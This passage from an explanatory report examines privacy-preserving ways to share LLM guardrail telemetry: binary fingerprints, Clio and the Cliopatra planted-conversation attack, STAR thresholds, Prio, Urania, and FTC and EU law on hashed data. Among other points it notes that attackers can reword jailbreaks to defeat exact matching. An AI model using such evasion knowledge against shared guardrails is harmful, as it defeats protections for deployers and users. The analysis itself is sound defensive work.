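Hua, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination*, found the same problem with 256-bit codes for private document search. To keep the whole code within a privacy budget of 16, randomised response had to flip 46.1% of the bits, and the search score fell to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they instead added noise to the numbers before taking their signs, the score at the same stated budget was 0.54. Noise mostly changes the signs of numbers close to zero, which carry less information about the text than large ones, whereas randomised response flips every bit with the same probability.

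BinaryShield's worst-case figure is too pessimistic for most pairs of prompts, because almost no two prompts have codes that differ everywhere. Two prompts that differ only in a small detail may have codes that differ in, say, five places, which lowers the budget separating them to 10 at α = 2. Even that hides very little from a recipient who has narrowed the choice to those two prompts and can compute both codes. By picking the prompt whose code agrees with the fingerprint in at least three of the five places, the recipient will be right about 98.6% of the time. If redaction left the day in the patient's message, the flips would probably not hide whether the test is on Thursday or Friday from someone who already knew the rest. They would do even less to hide that the message is about a medical appointment rather than, say, a tax return. Hua and colleagues designed their system to protect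 small details of a query, but it too leaves the topic distinguishable.

BinaryShield could hardly hide a prompt's topic, because recognising a reworded attack partly means recognising its topic. Any service that can fingerprint its own logs can also fingerprint a text of its choice and look for matches, as a member of a hash-sharing pool can.

Privacy budgets also add up when the same prompt produces several fingerprints. BinaryShield's published algorithm flips a new random set of bits each time it runs, so someone with many fingerprints of one prompt could compare them and work out most of the original bits. Hua and colleagues avoid this by storing the first noisy code for a query and sending it again whenever the query recurs.

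### Recovery from binary codes

A large worst-case budget means that the mathematical guarantee is weak, but it doesn't show that anyone can turn a fingerprint back into a prompt. Gill says that the evaluation did not test resistance to reconstruction, and describes that as a separate concern from the paper's focus. The paper leaves the choice of budget to each organisation's privacy team, although it suggests that values of α between 2 and 2.5 suit sharing inside a company.

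The bit flips alone do not make it impossible to reconstruct the patient's message. A bit that flips 12% of the time can carry at most about 0.47 bits of information, so 768 such bits could carry at most about 360, which is more than the roughly 200 bits in the message. The real amount must be lower because many of the numbers in an embedding record overlapping information, so this calculation does not show that reconstruction is possible either.

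Chakraborttii and colleagues ran the closest published test of the sign step. They reduced embeddings of Wikipedia articles to one bit per number and ran Vec2Text on the resulting codes. They scored the reconstructions with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The score was 0.207 for full embeddings and 0.123 for one-bit codes, or 59% as high.

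That percentage overstates how much survived. Vec2Text writes fluent sentences whatever numbers it receives, and some of their common words match the original by chance. When the researchers added enough noise to overwhelm the embeddings, the score was still about 0.073. After subtracting that baseline from both scores, the score for the one-bit codes is a little over a third of the score for full embeddings.

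This test involved no random flips, so BinaryShield's fingerprints should reveal less. But the test used a version of Vec2Text trained on full embeddings, with no adjustment for missing detail. Wang and colleagues recovered considerably more by adapting their program to noisy embeddings, and a program adapted to binary codes might also recover more.

Hua and colleagues tested noisy binary codes against programs that reconstruct text and others that guess its topic, sentiment or author. They found that the codes leaked substantially less than ordinary embeddings. In one example, the query asked who made the poppies at the Tower of London. The documents with the closest codes were about Downing Street, paper poppies on Anzac Day and the Eiffel Tower, while the one with the answer ranked 1,439th. From these matches, an observer might have inferred that the query involved London, poppies and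 a tower, but not what it asked.

That result is encouraging for the general approach, but it doesn't apply directly to BinaryShield. Hua and colleagues trained a special model to produce their 256-bit codes and added noise before taking the signs. BinaryShield's codes are at least three times as long, and at α = 2 the noise leaves 88% of their bits unchanged.

The strongest argument for BinaryShield is that its fingerprints are meant to stay within one company. Gill's threat model assumes that the attacker can send prompts but never sees a fingerprint or a log. Under that assumption, the recipients work for the same organisation and already have to follow its security rules. BinaryShield is clearly better than sending them the raw embeddings, because it first removes personal data, then keeps only one bit of each number in the embedding and flips some of those bits. Sharing nothing would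 protect users more, but each service would have to discover the same attack for itself.

Even inside a company, boundaries between services exist to keep some employees away from some users' data. In one of Gill's examples, a cloud provider's services belong to two separate corporate customers. Gill also suggests that the design could lead to industry-wide feeds like those that antivirus companies use. Such feeds would reach outsiders who could make their own fingerprints, a case the threat model rules out.

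## Reporting only what many users share

A hash, embedding or fingerprint represents one person's prompt. Another approach is to publish only what many people's prompts have in common. People using the pool might then learn that thousands of users had tried the same jailbreak, but nothing about a message that only one person sent.

Reporting only what many users share would hide the clinic patient's message about an HIV test. It would also hide most new attacks at first, because they tend to start with one person or a few.

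### What redaction leaves behind

Operators often begin by redacting names, phone numbers and other identifiers, as BinaryShield does. Redaction software misses some of these, and even perfect redaction leaves the context. A colleague who knew about the patient's Friday appointment might recognise the message even with the name removed.

A language model can go further by replacing the whole conversation with a short description. In *Cliopatra*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) measured how much personal detail remains in these descriptions. They generated 100 fictional medical conversations, each mentioning a person's age, gender, symptoms and illness. They then told four small models to describe what the user wanted and leave out personally identifiable information. The table shows how many of the 100 descriptions still contained each detail.

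| Model | Age | Gender | Symptoms | Illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 22 | 53 | 27 | 49 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 2 | 53 | 42 | 39 |
| LLaMA (8B) | 35 | 57 | 51 | 51 |
| Qwen 3 (4B) | 44 | 63 | 92 | 73 |

The models did not clearly violate their instructions, which gave names, locations, phone numbers and email addresses as examples of what to omit. A description of a medical conversation also isn't much use without the illness. But age, gender and illness together can identify someone in a small enough group, so a redacted description still needs further protection before anyone shares it.

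### How Clio groups conversations

The instructions in that experiment came from Clio, a tool that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude and renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how the tool works.

First, a Claude model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out private details. For the patient's message, it might write "correct the date of a medical appointment". Clio turns each description into an embedding and groups similar ones into clusters, so the patient's conversation might join hundreds of others about appointments. It then drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. It counts accounts as well as conversations because one person could fill a cluster by talking to Claude about the same rare disease every day.

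Next, a model reads a sample from each remaining cluster and writes a title and summary, again without private details. In a final audit, a model rates how well each summary protects privacy, and Clio removes any that contain private information. Clio arranges the remaining titles and summaries from broad topics to narrow ones. Analysts see these titles and summaries but not the conversations.

Clio costs about $49 to run on 100,000 conversations. When Anthropic tested it on 19,476 invented conversations, it assigned them to broad topics with 94% accuracy. A check on 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final summaries.

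Tamkin and colleagues rely on several imperfect layers of protection, hoping that one will catch what another misses. They don't offer a mathematical guarantee of privacy, which they say is difficult to provide for a system that produces free text.

### Looking for misuse with Clio

Anthropic also uses Clio to find people who break its rules. Tamkin and colleagues say that, for this work, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final audit, and can trace results back to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff can see these results. Anthropic tells users that its testing found no identifiable private information in Clio's outputs, but that assurance can't cover results that lead to an account.

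The searches have caught abuse that a guardrail checking one prompt at a time would probably miss. According to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), in September 2024 the company found a network of automated accounts using similar prompts to write spam for search engines, though no single conversation broke the rules. Other clusters led to accounts reselling access to Claude, and to a group that used one elaborate prompt for sexual role-play. Staff investigated the accounts before removing them, and Anthropic says it does not punish anyone automatically based on Clio's results.

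Clio also helped Anthropic find harmless conversations that its other detectors had flagged. These included questions about computer security, combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons, and job seekers' requests for help with their CVs. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the personal information in the CVs set off the detector. If so, some of the users wrongly flagged were those whose conversations revealed the most about them.

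Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, even for safety work. Tamkin and colleagues say it isn't useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

### Cliopatra and Anthropic's reply

A minimum cluster size protects people only if the other members of the cluster are real. To test what happens when they aren't, Annamalai and colleagues ran their own copy of Clio on 1,000 conversations from the WildChat collection, plus a fictional target's medical conversation. The attacker, an outsider who knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, tried to learn the target's illness by adding conversations to the system and reading the summaries it produced.

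The attacker could decline to answer when the summaries gave no clear result. When the copy of Clio ran on Qwen models, the attacker named an illness for 65% of the 100 targets and was right nearly every time. With Claude models, for which Anthropic had designed Clio's instructions, the attacker answered for only 17% but was always right. Guesses based only on age, gender and symptom were right for less than a quarter of those targets.

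Larger collections were safer. In a test with Claude models where the attacker knew five symptoms, the share of targets exposed fell from 26% among 1,000 conversations to 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. But the attacker was still right every time, so the few people exposed had no real protection.

The researchers separately tested the final audit on 163 summaries from which the attacker had confidently extracted an illness, and it flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them the best possible privacy score, on the grounds that they contained no names and only generic symptoms.

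When the researchers reported this to Anthropic, the company acknowledged the overall risk and commented on how feasible such an attack would be. It said it was exploring better filters for sensitive content and tighter limits on access to Clio.

In August 2026 Anthropic announced the results of a pilot that opened the tool to three outside research groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR. Each group designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's staff read every cluster before the researchers received the results, which contained only cluster descriptions and counts. Anthropic then published the same data.

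The company shared most of the studies' findings on misuse but withheld details of how users had bypassed its safeguards. That is sensible for a public release, but another deployer trying to block a new jailbreak would need those details.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes an outside audit in which a team at Imperial College London had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to identify anyone from the clusters. The team re-identified no one, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description echoed the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially in future studies.

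Annamalai and colleagues object that neither the audit nor Anthropic's report considered an attacker like theirs. They seem to be right about the audit, because the Imperial team received finished clusters and so could not plant conversations and see what came out.

The objection is only partly fair to Anthropic's report. In its published threat model, which it updated after giving it to the auditors, Anthropic does discuss planted conversations. It considers the attack possible but far too difficult for the reward. An outsider would not know a study's question or dates in advance, and the planted conversations would have to get through random sampling, automated checks and human review.

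Random sampling may be the best of these defences, because an attack can succeed only if the target's conversation is also in the sample. If a study sampled one conversation in every 1,000, there would be a 99.9% chance that it left out the target's.

Anthropic's argument is weaker against someone with inside knowledge. Anthropic considers an outsider who plants conversations and, separately, a researcher who asks malicious questions. It does not address another concern of Annamalai and colleagues, that a researcher or a researcher's acquaintance who knows what a study will ask could plant conversations to match. A higher minimum would force such a person to plant more conversations but would not rule out the attack.

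### Reports that stay sealed until enough people send them

Clio's operator can read every conversation and chooses to hide the rare ones. In *STAR*, Davidson, Genereux and colleagues (2021) designed a system whose operator can't read a report until a set number of users have sent the same one. Most of them worked at Brave, which makes a web browser, and they wanted to learn how people used software without collecting identifying information.

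Each user's software encrypts its report with a key derived from the text, so identical texts produce identical keys. It also sends one share of the secret behind the key. The shares are points on a curve. If the threshold is *k*, the curve has the equation

P(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

where *s* is the secret. Everyone with the same text gets the same curve and sends a different point on it. With a threshold of two, the curve is a straight line. One point could lie on any number of lines and reveals nothing about *s*, but two points fix the line. In the same way, *k* points reveal *s*, and the server can then decrypt all the matching reports. Any smaller number reveals nothing about it.

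A key derived from the text alone would let the server test guesses, as with a plain hash. To prevent this, the software derives the key with help from a second server, which applies its own secret key through the kind of oblivious function described earlier and never sees the text. The second server replaces its secret key before anyone sends a report. The first server would therefore have to choose its guesses before seeing any reports, and the second could limit how many it made. This protection depends on the two servers not working together.

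Suppose the maker of a desktop AI assistant collects flagged prompts this way, with a threshold of 50 users. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Flagged prompt | Users who sent it | What the maker learns |
|---|---|---|
| A well-known jailbreak | 1,840 | The text |
| "Can you get HIV from kissing?" | 73 | The text |
| A new jailbreak on its first day | 31 | That 31 sealed reports match |
| The patient's message about an HIV test | 1 | That one sealed report matches no other |

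The maker can read the health question but not the patient's message. Reading the question does little harm because 73 people sent it. If the reports travel through a relay that removes IP addresses, as Davidson and colleagues suggest, the maker doesn't learn who those people were.

The maker also cannot read the new jailbreak. Lowering the threshold to 30 would make it readable, but would do the same for a confidential memo that 35 employees of one company had pasted into the assistant. Whether a text meets the threshold depends only on how many people sent it, not on how private it is.

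Rewording causes a bigger loss because STAR, like exact hashing, matches only identical texts. If 400 people each changed a few different words of the jailbreak, the maker would receive 400 reports, no two of which matched. Attackers who knew this could keep the maker unable to read reports of an attack indefinitely.

Fake accounts can push a report over the threshold. An employer with 49 of them could submit a memo from each. If an employee had pasted in exactly the same text, their report would then become readable, along with anything attached to it, such as a region. The maker can see which sealed reports match, so it could learn how many others had sent the memo by submitting one fake report containing it, without reaching the threshold.

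Davidson and colleagues don't try to prevent this and say that no threshold system can avoid it. But fake accounts are less dangerous in STAR than in Cliopatra, where the attacker discovered an illness they didn't already know about. Fake reports in STAR must contain the exact text, so an attacker can use them to confirm a suspicion but not to uncover an unknown message. The operator can also make fake accounts harder to create, for instance by checking identities.

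STAR is practical to run. A server can process a million reports in about 20 seconds, and an open-source version was already in large-scale use when Davidson and colleagues described it.

### Totals from servers that see no single report

Sometimes an operator only needs to know how often something happened. A method called Prio lets two servers add up numbers from many users without revealing any individual user's number to either server.

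Suppose a guardrail flagged 3 prompts from one user, none from a second and 1 from a third. The users' software splits each number into two random-looking parts and sends one part to each server. In this example, sums wrap around at 100, so the first user's 3 can be split into 61 and 42, because 61 + 42 = 103 counts as 3.

| User | Flagged prompts | Part sent to server A | Part sent to server B |
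|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 61 | 42 |
| Second | 0 | 17 | 83 |
| Third | 1 | 90 | 11 |
| Total after wrapping | 4 | 68 | 36 |

Each server adds up its own column. The totals add up to 104, which wraps around to 4, the correct answer. A single part reveals nothing, because any part could belong to any number.

Two draft documents cover systems of this kind. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026), from a cryptography group at the Internet Research Task Force, sets out the calculations, which also let the servers reject invalid numbers without seeing them. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) specifies how users' software and the servers exchange messages. It is meant to become a standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force, a separate body that develops many of the internet's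 technical standards.

The proposed standard reached version 20 in October 2026 but was still unfinished. The working group had hoped to submit it for publication in December 2023, but was still waiting for revisions and for another document that the standard depends on.

The protocol keeps individual numbers private as long as at least one of the two servers is honest. The servers' operators also need to be independent in practice. Geoghegan and colleagues warn that if both operators stored their unencrypted parts of the numbers with the same cloud company, that company could reassemble the numbers.

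Fake accounts can distort the totals, because the servers can check that a number is valid but not that it is true. They can also expose a real user's number. If the servers release a total once 100 users have reported, and 99 of them are fake and report zero, the total is the remaining user's number. Geoghegan and colleagues suggest authenticating users, limiting how often each one can report and adding random noise to the totals. They don't recommend a specific minimum, because the right one depends on what the operator is measuring.

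An operator could use Prio to count how many prompts its guardrail flagged in each category. The parcel company's record from the earlier example would add one to the self-harm total, and nobody could match it with a work log.

However, the operator has to choose the categories in advance, and Davidson and colleagues point out that Prio doesn't handle text. A new kind of attack would be counted under an existing heading or under "other". A sudden rise in "other" might alert the operator to a problem but wouldn't indicate what it was.

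### Summaries with a privacy budget

Differential privacy adds enough random noise to hide any one person's contribution, so it can protect a person even when everyone else in the data is fake. Noise distorts a total less than it distorts BinaryShield's fingerprints, because one person's contribution is already a small part of the total.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, used differential privacy to build an alternative to Clio. Their guarantee compares two collections of conversations, *x* and *x′*, that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. For any possible set of results *E*, the system *M* must satisfy

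Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here ε is the privacy budget, and δ is a tiny allowance for the guarantee to fail. When ε is small, the results look almost the same with or without any particular conversation, so they can't reveal much about it.

Like Clio, Urania groups conversations by their embeddings, but it adds noise when choosing cluster centres and when counting each cluster's members. It skips clusters whose noisy count is too low. A language model then tags a sample of conversations with up to five keywords each, chosen from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the keywords with the highest noisy counts. A model writes the summary from those keywords alone.

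The model that writes Clio's summaries reads descriptions of individual conversations, so it can repeat details from one of them. The model that writes Urania's summaries never sees a conversation, and Urania's privacy guarantee does not depend on any model following its instructions.

The noise removes a lot of detail, though. Liu and colleagues ran Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M and checked how many of the topics found by a simplified version of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries. Their weakest privacy setting covered 72% of the topics, and the budgets for its separate steps add up to about 17. The strongest setting, with a total of about 5, covered only 8%, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even a budget of 5 is not very strict, since it allows one conversation to make a result about 148 times as likely.

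In a later Google study, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) applied Urania to 2.1 million conversations in which people had used Gemini to make or edit images. Their total privacy budget was much smaller, at most 0.04, so including any one conversation could make a published result at most about 4% more likely. They also removed clusters of fewer than 50 conversations.

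They still found more than 800 clusters, including portraits in the style of oil paintings, restaurant menus and pictures of people in Brazil football shirts. These were all popular uses, and the study did not measure which topics the noise hid.

The guarantee applies per conversation rather than per person. Privacy budgets add up, so the limit for someone with 100 conversations in Google's sample would be 4 instead of 0.04, and those conversations together could make a result up to 55 times as likely as it would be without them. Liu and colleagues describe protecting all of a user's conversations as an open problem.

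An attacker can't use fake accounts to cancel out the noise, because the privacy guarantee holds even against someone who wrote every other conversation in the collection. But an attacker can still use them to mislead the operator by making a topic look more popular than it is.

Annamalai and colleagues tested their attack on a version of Urania set up to be as vulnerable as possible. With Claude models and a privacy budget of 25, the attacker was right 48% of the time, compared with 100% against Clio. At a budget of 50, this rose to 65%. With Qwen models, the attacker was still always right. Both budgets are far too large to guarantee much, so the test shows that noise can help even when the formal protection is weak. Kairouz worked on both Cliopatra and Urania, but the comparison does not flatter Urania, since the attack still succeeded against it in some settings.

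Noise can make small counts in a guardrail pool unreliable. Take the invented counts from the threshold example. If the desktop assistant's maker used a privacy budget of 0.04 on a single count, the noise would change the result by 25 on average. That would hardly affect the count for the well-known jailbreak, which 1,840 people sent. For the new jailbreak, which 31 people sent, the maker could easily see a count of 10 or 60, and it could see 31 for a prompt that almost nobody had sent.

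With a privacy budget of 1, the average error would be less than one report, so the 31 senders would stand out. But the maker would have to know which prompt to count, and nobody will have identified a new attack on its first day. Urania's keyword list has the same limitation. A new jailbreak might appear in its summaries only as "role-play" or "instructions", and only if enough people had used it to form a cluster.

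## When the law counts hashed telemetry as personal data

Neither US nor EU authorities treat data as anonymous just because it has been hashed. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) looks closely at what a company tells people about their data, while under EU law, whether data is personal depends on whether its holder could identify a person. The same record can therefore be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another in the EU.

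### The FTC's objection to hashing

In a 2024 blog post, *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous*, FTC staff wrote that data are anonymous only if nobody can ever connect them to a person again. They said companies should not act as if hashing achieves this, or claim that it does.

They also object because a hash lets a company recognise the same person or device each time it appears, even if nobody reverses the hash. In 2015 the FTC brought a case against Nomi, which tracked shoppers in stores by the numbers their devices use to connect to networks. Nomi hashed these numbers before storing them, but the FTC said in its complaint that the result was "still a persistent unique identifier".

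BetterHelp, an online therapy service, sent Facebook hashed email addresses that Facebook could match to its own users. According to the FTC, BetterHelp knew that Facebook would undo the hashing. Facebook allegedly learned who was seeking counselling and used this to target advertisements at them. In July 2023 the FTC gave final approval to an order that bans BetterHelp from sharing sensitive health data for advertising.

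The two newest cases in the post involved device and advertising identifiers instead of hashes. The FTC accused Premom, a fertility app, of sharing such identifiers after promising to share only "non-identifiable data". In January 2024 it accused InMarket of using a device identifier to track people across apps without their informed consent. The staff argue that an identifier's appearance makes no difference if a company can use it to follow someone.

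In a footnote, the staff limit their argument to privacy claims and say that secure hash functions have valid uses for security. They therefore don't object to a guardrail that uses hashes to recognise a known jailbreak, but they would probably object if its maker called the hashes anonymous. The post is a warning about enforcement, not a regulation, and none of its cases involved prompts.

SafePrompt claims that its records are "anonymised" once only hashes remain. FTC staff warn against similar claims, at least for hashed IP addresses. SafePrompt can reply that it changes those hashes every day, so they are less persistent than Nomi's. A hash of a prompt without a user code is less like the FTC's examples, because it identifies a text and not a user.

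### Personal for the sender but not the recipient

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information relating to an "identified or identifiable" person, but not anonymous data. A deployer that shares pseudonymised records therefore needs to know whether those records count as personal data for everyone as long as someone holds the list that connects codes to names.

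The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, answered this question in September 2025, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) and the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks. Its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), summarises the dispute. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular collapsed, the SRB asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which was assessing the effects of the collapse.

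The SRB sent Deloitte 1,104 comments, each labelled with a code, according to the full judgment, which the legal research service Lexploria reproduces. Only the SRB could connect the codes to the people who wrote the comments. Some of them submitted five complaints to the EDPS because the SRB's privacy statement hadn't mentioned Deloitte, and the EDPS sided with them.

The Court disagreed with the EDPS's broader argument that coded data are always personal if someone can decode them. The comments were personal data for the SRB, which held the names. They might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could neither undo the coding nor identify people in another way, such as by comparing the comments with other data. The Court didn't decide whether Deloitte could have identified people.

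But the Court agreed with the EDPS that the SRB had to tell people that Deloitte might receive their comments, even if Deloitte could not identify anyone from them. This duty applies when an organisation collects the data, and at that point the comments were personal data for the SRB. People need to know who will receive their data so that they can decide whether to hand it over.

The Court also held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it. This presumably applies to opinions in prompts too, so a deployer would struggle to argue that a flagged political opinion relates only to the chatbot's security.

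The Court interpreted the data protection rules for EU institutions, but noted that they define personal data in essentially the same way as the GDPR. It set aside a lower court's ruling in the SRB's favour and sent the case back.

### Three tests for anonymous data

In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, published a consultation draft that builds on the judgment. *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) updates advice from 2014. Comments closed on 30 October 2026, and the final version may differ.

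In the EDPB's view, an organisation identifies a person when it can distinguish them from others and treat them differently, even if it doesn't know their name. In one of its examples, several websites send an advertising company codes derived from visitors' devices. The company has no names or email addresses, but the EDPB considers the visitors identified because the company uses the codes to recognise them across the sites and choose their advertisements.

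SafePrompt uses hashed IP addresses in a similar way, to select requests from addresses with a bad history for closer analysis. By the EDPB's reasoning, those hashes are probably personal data for SafePrompt as long as it can match new requests to them, even after it deletes the raw addresses.

The EDPB proposes three tests for less obvious cases. For example, suppose the clinic's guardrail flags the patient's message about an HIV test and creates a record with a SHA-256 hash of the message, a random code for the patient's account, the exact time and the category "prompt injection". The clinic keeps the table that connects the code to the patient. The definition of linkage below comes from the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

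| Test | Data pass if | Result for the clinic's record |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | No combination of values belongs to only one person | Fails, because the code belongs only to this patient |
| No Linkage | Nobody can link a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record about the same person in another dataset | Fails, because the clinic's server log shows the patient's account in use at that exact time |
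| No Inference | Nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person from the data | Fails, because someone with the log could conclude that the guardrail had flagged this patient as an attacker |

A conclusion is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights or interests, if it depends on the data, and if it does not follow from general knowledge. The EDPB suggests removing the person's records and checking whether the conclusion still follows. If it does, it comes from knowledge about people in general. Urania's privacy guarantee uses a similar comparison between collections with and without one conversation.

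Totals can fail the inference test too. In the EDPB's example, a company publishes the combined pay of its engineers, €550,000. An internal report shows that it has six engineers, and that five of them form a team with combined pay of €480,000. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. Guardrail counts could expose a user in the same way if two published totals differed by one person.

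Data that pass all three tests are anonymous. Failing a test does not necessarily make data personal, because a record can be unique without revealing who it describes, as in the earlier studies of re-identification. The organisation then has to ask whether anyone could use the record to single out a person. If it can link the record to another dataset, it should check whether the combined data identify someone and, if not, repeat the three tests on them.

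The clinic can run the tests in two ways. The simplified approach ignores differences between recipients, so the data fail the linkage test just because the clinic's server log exists. Under the contextual approach, the clinic considers which recipients could actually get the log. The EDPB lets organisations start with the simplified approach and switch to the contextual one if the data fail.

Under either approach, data count as anonymous if the chance of identifying someone is insignificant in practice, for instance because it would take a disproportionate amount of time and money. The EDPB warns that AI agents are likely to reduce the time and money needed. This fits the results of Lermen and colleagues, whose agent identified people for a few dollars each.

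### One record sent to three recipients

The patient's record is personal data for the clinic, which can look up the code. Whether it is personal data elsewhere depends on who receives it and what they do with it.

Suppose first that the clinic sends the record to its guardrail vendor, which analyses it on the clinic's instructions. The EDPB says that a company processing data for another organisation must judge whether the data is personal from that organisation's perspective. The clinic can identify the patient, so the record is also personal data for the vendor, even if the vendor cannot identify the patient itself. The EDPB argues that organisations could otherwise escape the GDPR by outsourcing their work.

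This is one of the draft's more debatable points. Deloitte also worked under a contract with the SRB, yet the Court accepted that the comments might not be personal data for Deloitte. The judgment doesn't settle the matter, because the Court did not examine the EDPS's argument that Deloitte's contract made a difference. *Anonymous to whom* (2026), by the law firm Slaughter and May, calls the draft less helpful here than on other points.

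A vendor that also uses its customers' records to build its own threat database is no longer just following their instructions. For that use, the vendor's own ability to identify people should count in deciding whether the records are personal data. This would help a vendor that received only the hashed record, but not one that also received the patient's original message and IP address.

If the clinic sends the record to an independent pool that decides for itself how to use it, the pool can judge from its own perspective whether the record is personal data. A research institute can do the same in one of the EDPB's examples, where it receives coded patient records from a hospital. The pool has neither the clinic's table nor the clinic's server log, and the message is too long to guess, so the record could well be anonymous for the pool.

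The hash might still not be personal data even if the pool reversed it. If the patient had asked only "Can you get HIV from kissing?", the pool could guess the question but still not know who had asked it. The test in EU law is whether a person can be identified, so recovering the text matters only if it helps identify someone, as it would if the message contained a name.

The pool loses this advantage if it passes the record to someone who can identify the patient. For example, the company that hosts the clinic's website might also be a member of the pool and have a copy of the server log. If the pool is reasonably likely to send the record to members, and it can't rule out that one of them could identify the patient, the record is personal data for the transfer and for that member's use of it. It also becomes personal data, indirectly, for the pool.

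The pool might try to solve this by making members promise in a contract not to identify anyone. The EDPB gives such promises limited weight because the parties can change or ignore a contract. A contract can support technical protections but doesn't count as a legal prohibition.

A law against identification carries more weight, because the EDPB assumes that people generally obey the law. That assumption fails if there is good evidence of a real risk that they won't, such as weak enforcement or earlier breaches in similar cases. In the draft's example, a media company shares coded data but keeps the information needed to decode them on poorly protected servers. The data are anonymous for the public authority meant to receive them, but not for foreign hackers who could steal both the data and the decoding information.

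The pool also shouldn't argue that its members have no reason to care about one patient. The EDPB points out that motives are hard to prove and can change, and that someone might identify a person by accident or because an outside party forces them to. But it allows organisations to consider whether identification would be worth the cost and risk. A member's lack of technical skill offers little protection if the member could easily hire someone to do the work.

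If the law gives the pool a way to obtain identifying information from someone else, the EDPB also counts that as a means the pool is reasonably likely to use to identify people. A pool that stores attackers' IP addresses would need to consider this if it could legally ask for the names of the people who used them.

Finally, suppose the clinic publishes the record in a feed that anyone can download. Its readers could include the website's hosting company, a curious colleague of the patient and people who have stolen the clinic's logs. In an earlier case about an EU press release, the Court considered what investigative journalists could find out, because the release was meant for journalists. The clinic can hardly show that no reader of a public feed could trace the record to the patient, so it should treat the record as personal data.

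One such record can make the whole feed personal data. The EDPB says that a dataset is anonymous only if it protects everyone in it, and that an organisation must treat a mixed dataset as personal data unless it handles the personal and anonymous parts separately. A feed could contain 9,999 hashes of public jailbreaks and still fall under the GDPR because of the patient's record. Without that record, and with no times or user codes, the feed would have a much better claim to be anonymous.

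In all three cases, the clinic must tell patients who will receive their data, or at least what kinds of organisation, even if the recipient can't identify them. It also needs a legal basis for producing the hashed record, because the EDPB treats anonymisation as a use of personal data. A clinic using HiveFence might struggle to explain this to its patients because the product's documentation has gaps.

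### The dispute over redefining personal data

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, wants to change the definition of personal data through its Digital Omnibus, a November 2025 package of amendments to EU digital laws. The Commission calls the package "a set of technical amendments" that would bring immediate relief to businesses, public bodies and citizens and make the EU more competitive, as Privacy World's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026) reports. The new definition is meant to write the Court's recent rulings into law, especially the SRB judgment, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2026).

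Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for every organisation just because one could identify the person. It also would not become personal data for an organisation "merely because a potential subsequent recipient" could identify that person. The Commission would gain the power to specify when pseudonymised data no longer count as personal.

The *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 2/2026* (2026) urged lawmakers to reject these changes. It argued that the new definition would go far beyond a technical amendment, narrow what counts as personal data and weaken a fundamental right. It also said the Commission should not decide when pseudonymised data stop being personal, because that decision determines where data protection law applies.

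The EDPB and EDPS's most specific objection is to the proposed sentence about later recipients, which they say contradicts the SRB judgment, according to Matheson's *EDPB EDPS publish opinion on Digital Omnibus proposal*. The Court had confirmed that when an organisation makes data available to someone who can identify a person, the data become personal for both the organisation and the recipient.

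The two data protection bodies have the better argument on later recipients, although the Commission is right that the Court rejected a single answer for everyone. The Court relied on the rule about onward transfer to explain why its flexible approach would not let organisations escape the law, and the Commission's sentence would weaken that rule. Under that sentence, the independent pool could argue that the patient's record was not personal data in its hands, even if it planned to send the record to the clinic's hosting company.

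The member states' governments have sided with the data protection bodies. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their negotiating position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation. Negotiations with the European Parliament could not begin until Parliament had agreed its own position. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) counted more than 1,000 amendments in Parliament on the GDPR and online privacy rules. The package was still a proposal in mid-November, so the existing definition continued to apply.

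### Sharing personal data for security

A deployer can still share telemetry lawfully if it is personal data. The GDPR's introductory text recognises network and information security as a legitimate interest, as long as an organisation uses only personal data that are strictly necessary and proportionate. A deployer relying on this must weigh the security benefit against the effect on users. Sharing a hash of a new jailbreak would be much easier to justify than sharing the patient's whole record, because the record wouldn't help anyone stop an attack.

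Health data need a justification beyond a legitimate interest, such as the patient's explicit consent. The message about an HIV test would almost certainly count as health data for the clinic. The parcel company's record of a prompt flagged for self-harm might count too if the company could connect it to an employee. In both cases, if the guardrail flagged a harmless message about someone's health by mistake, sharing it would be hard to defend legally as a security measure.

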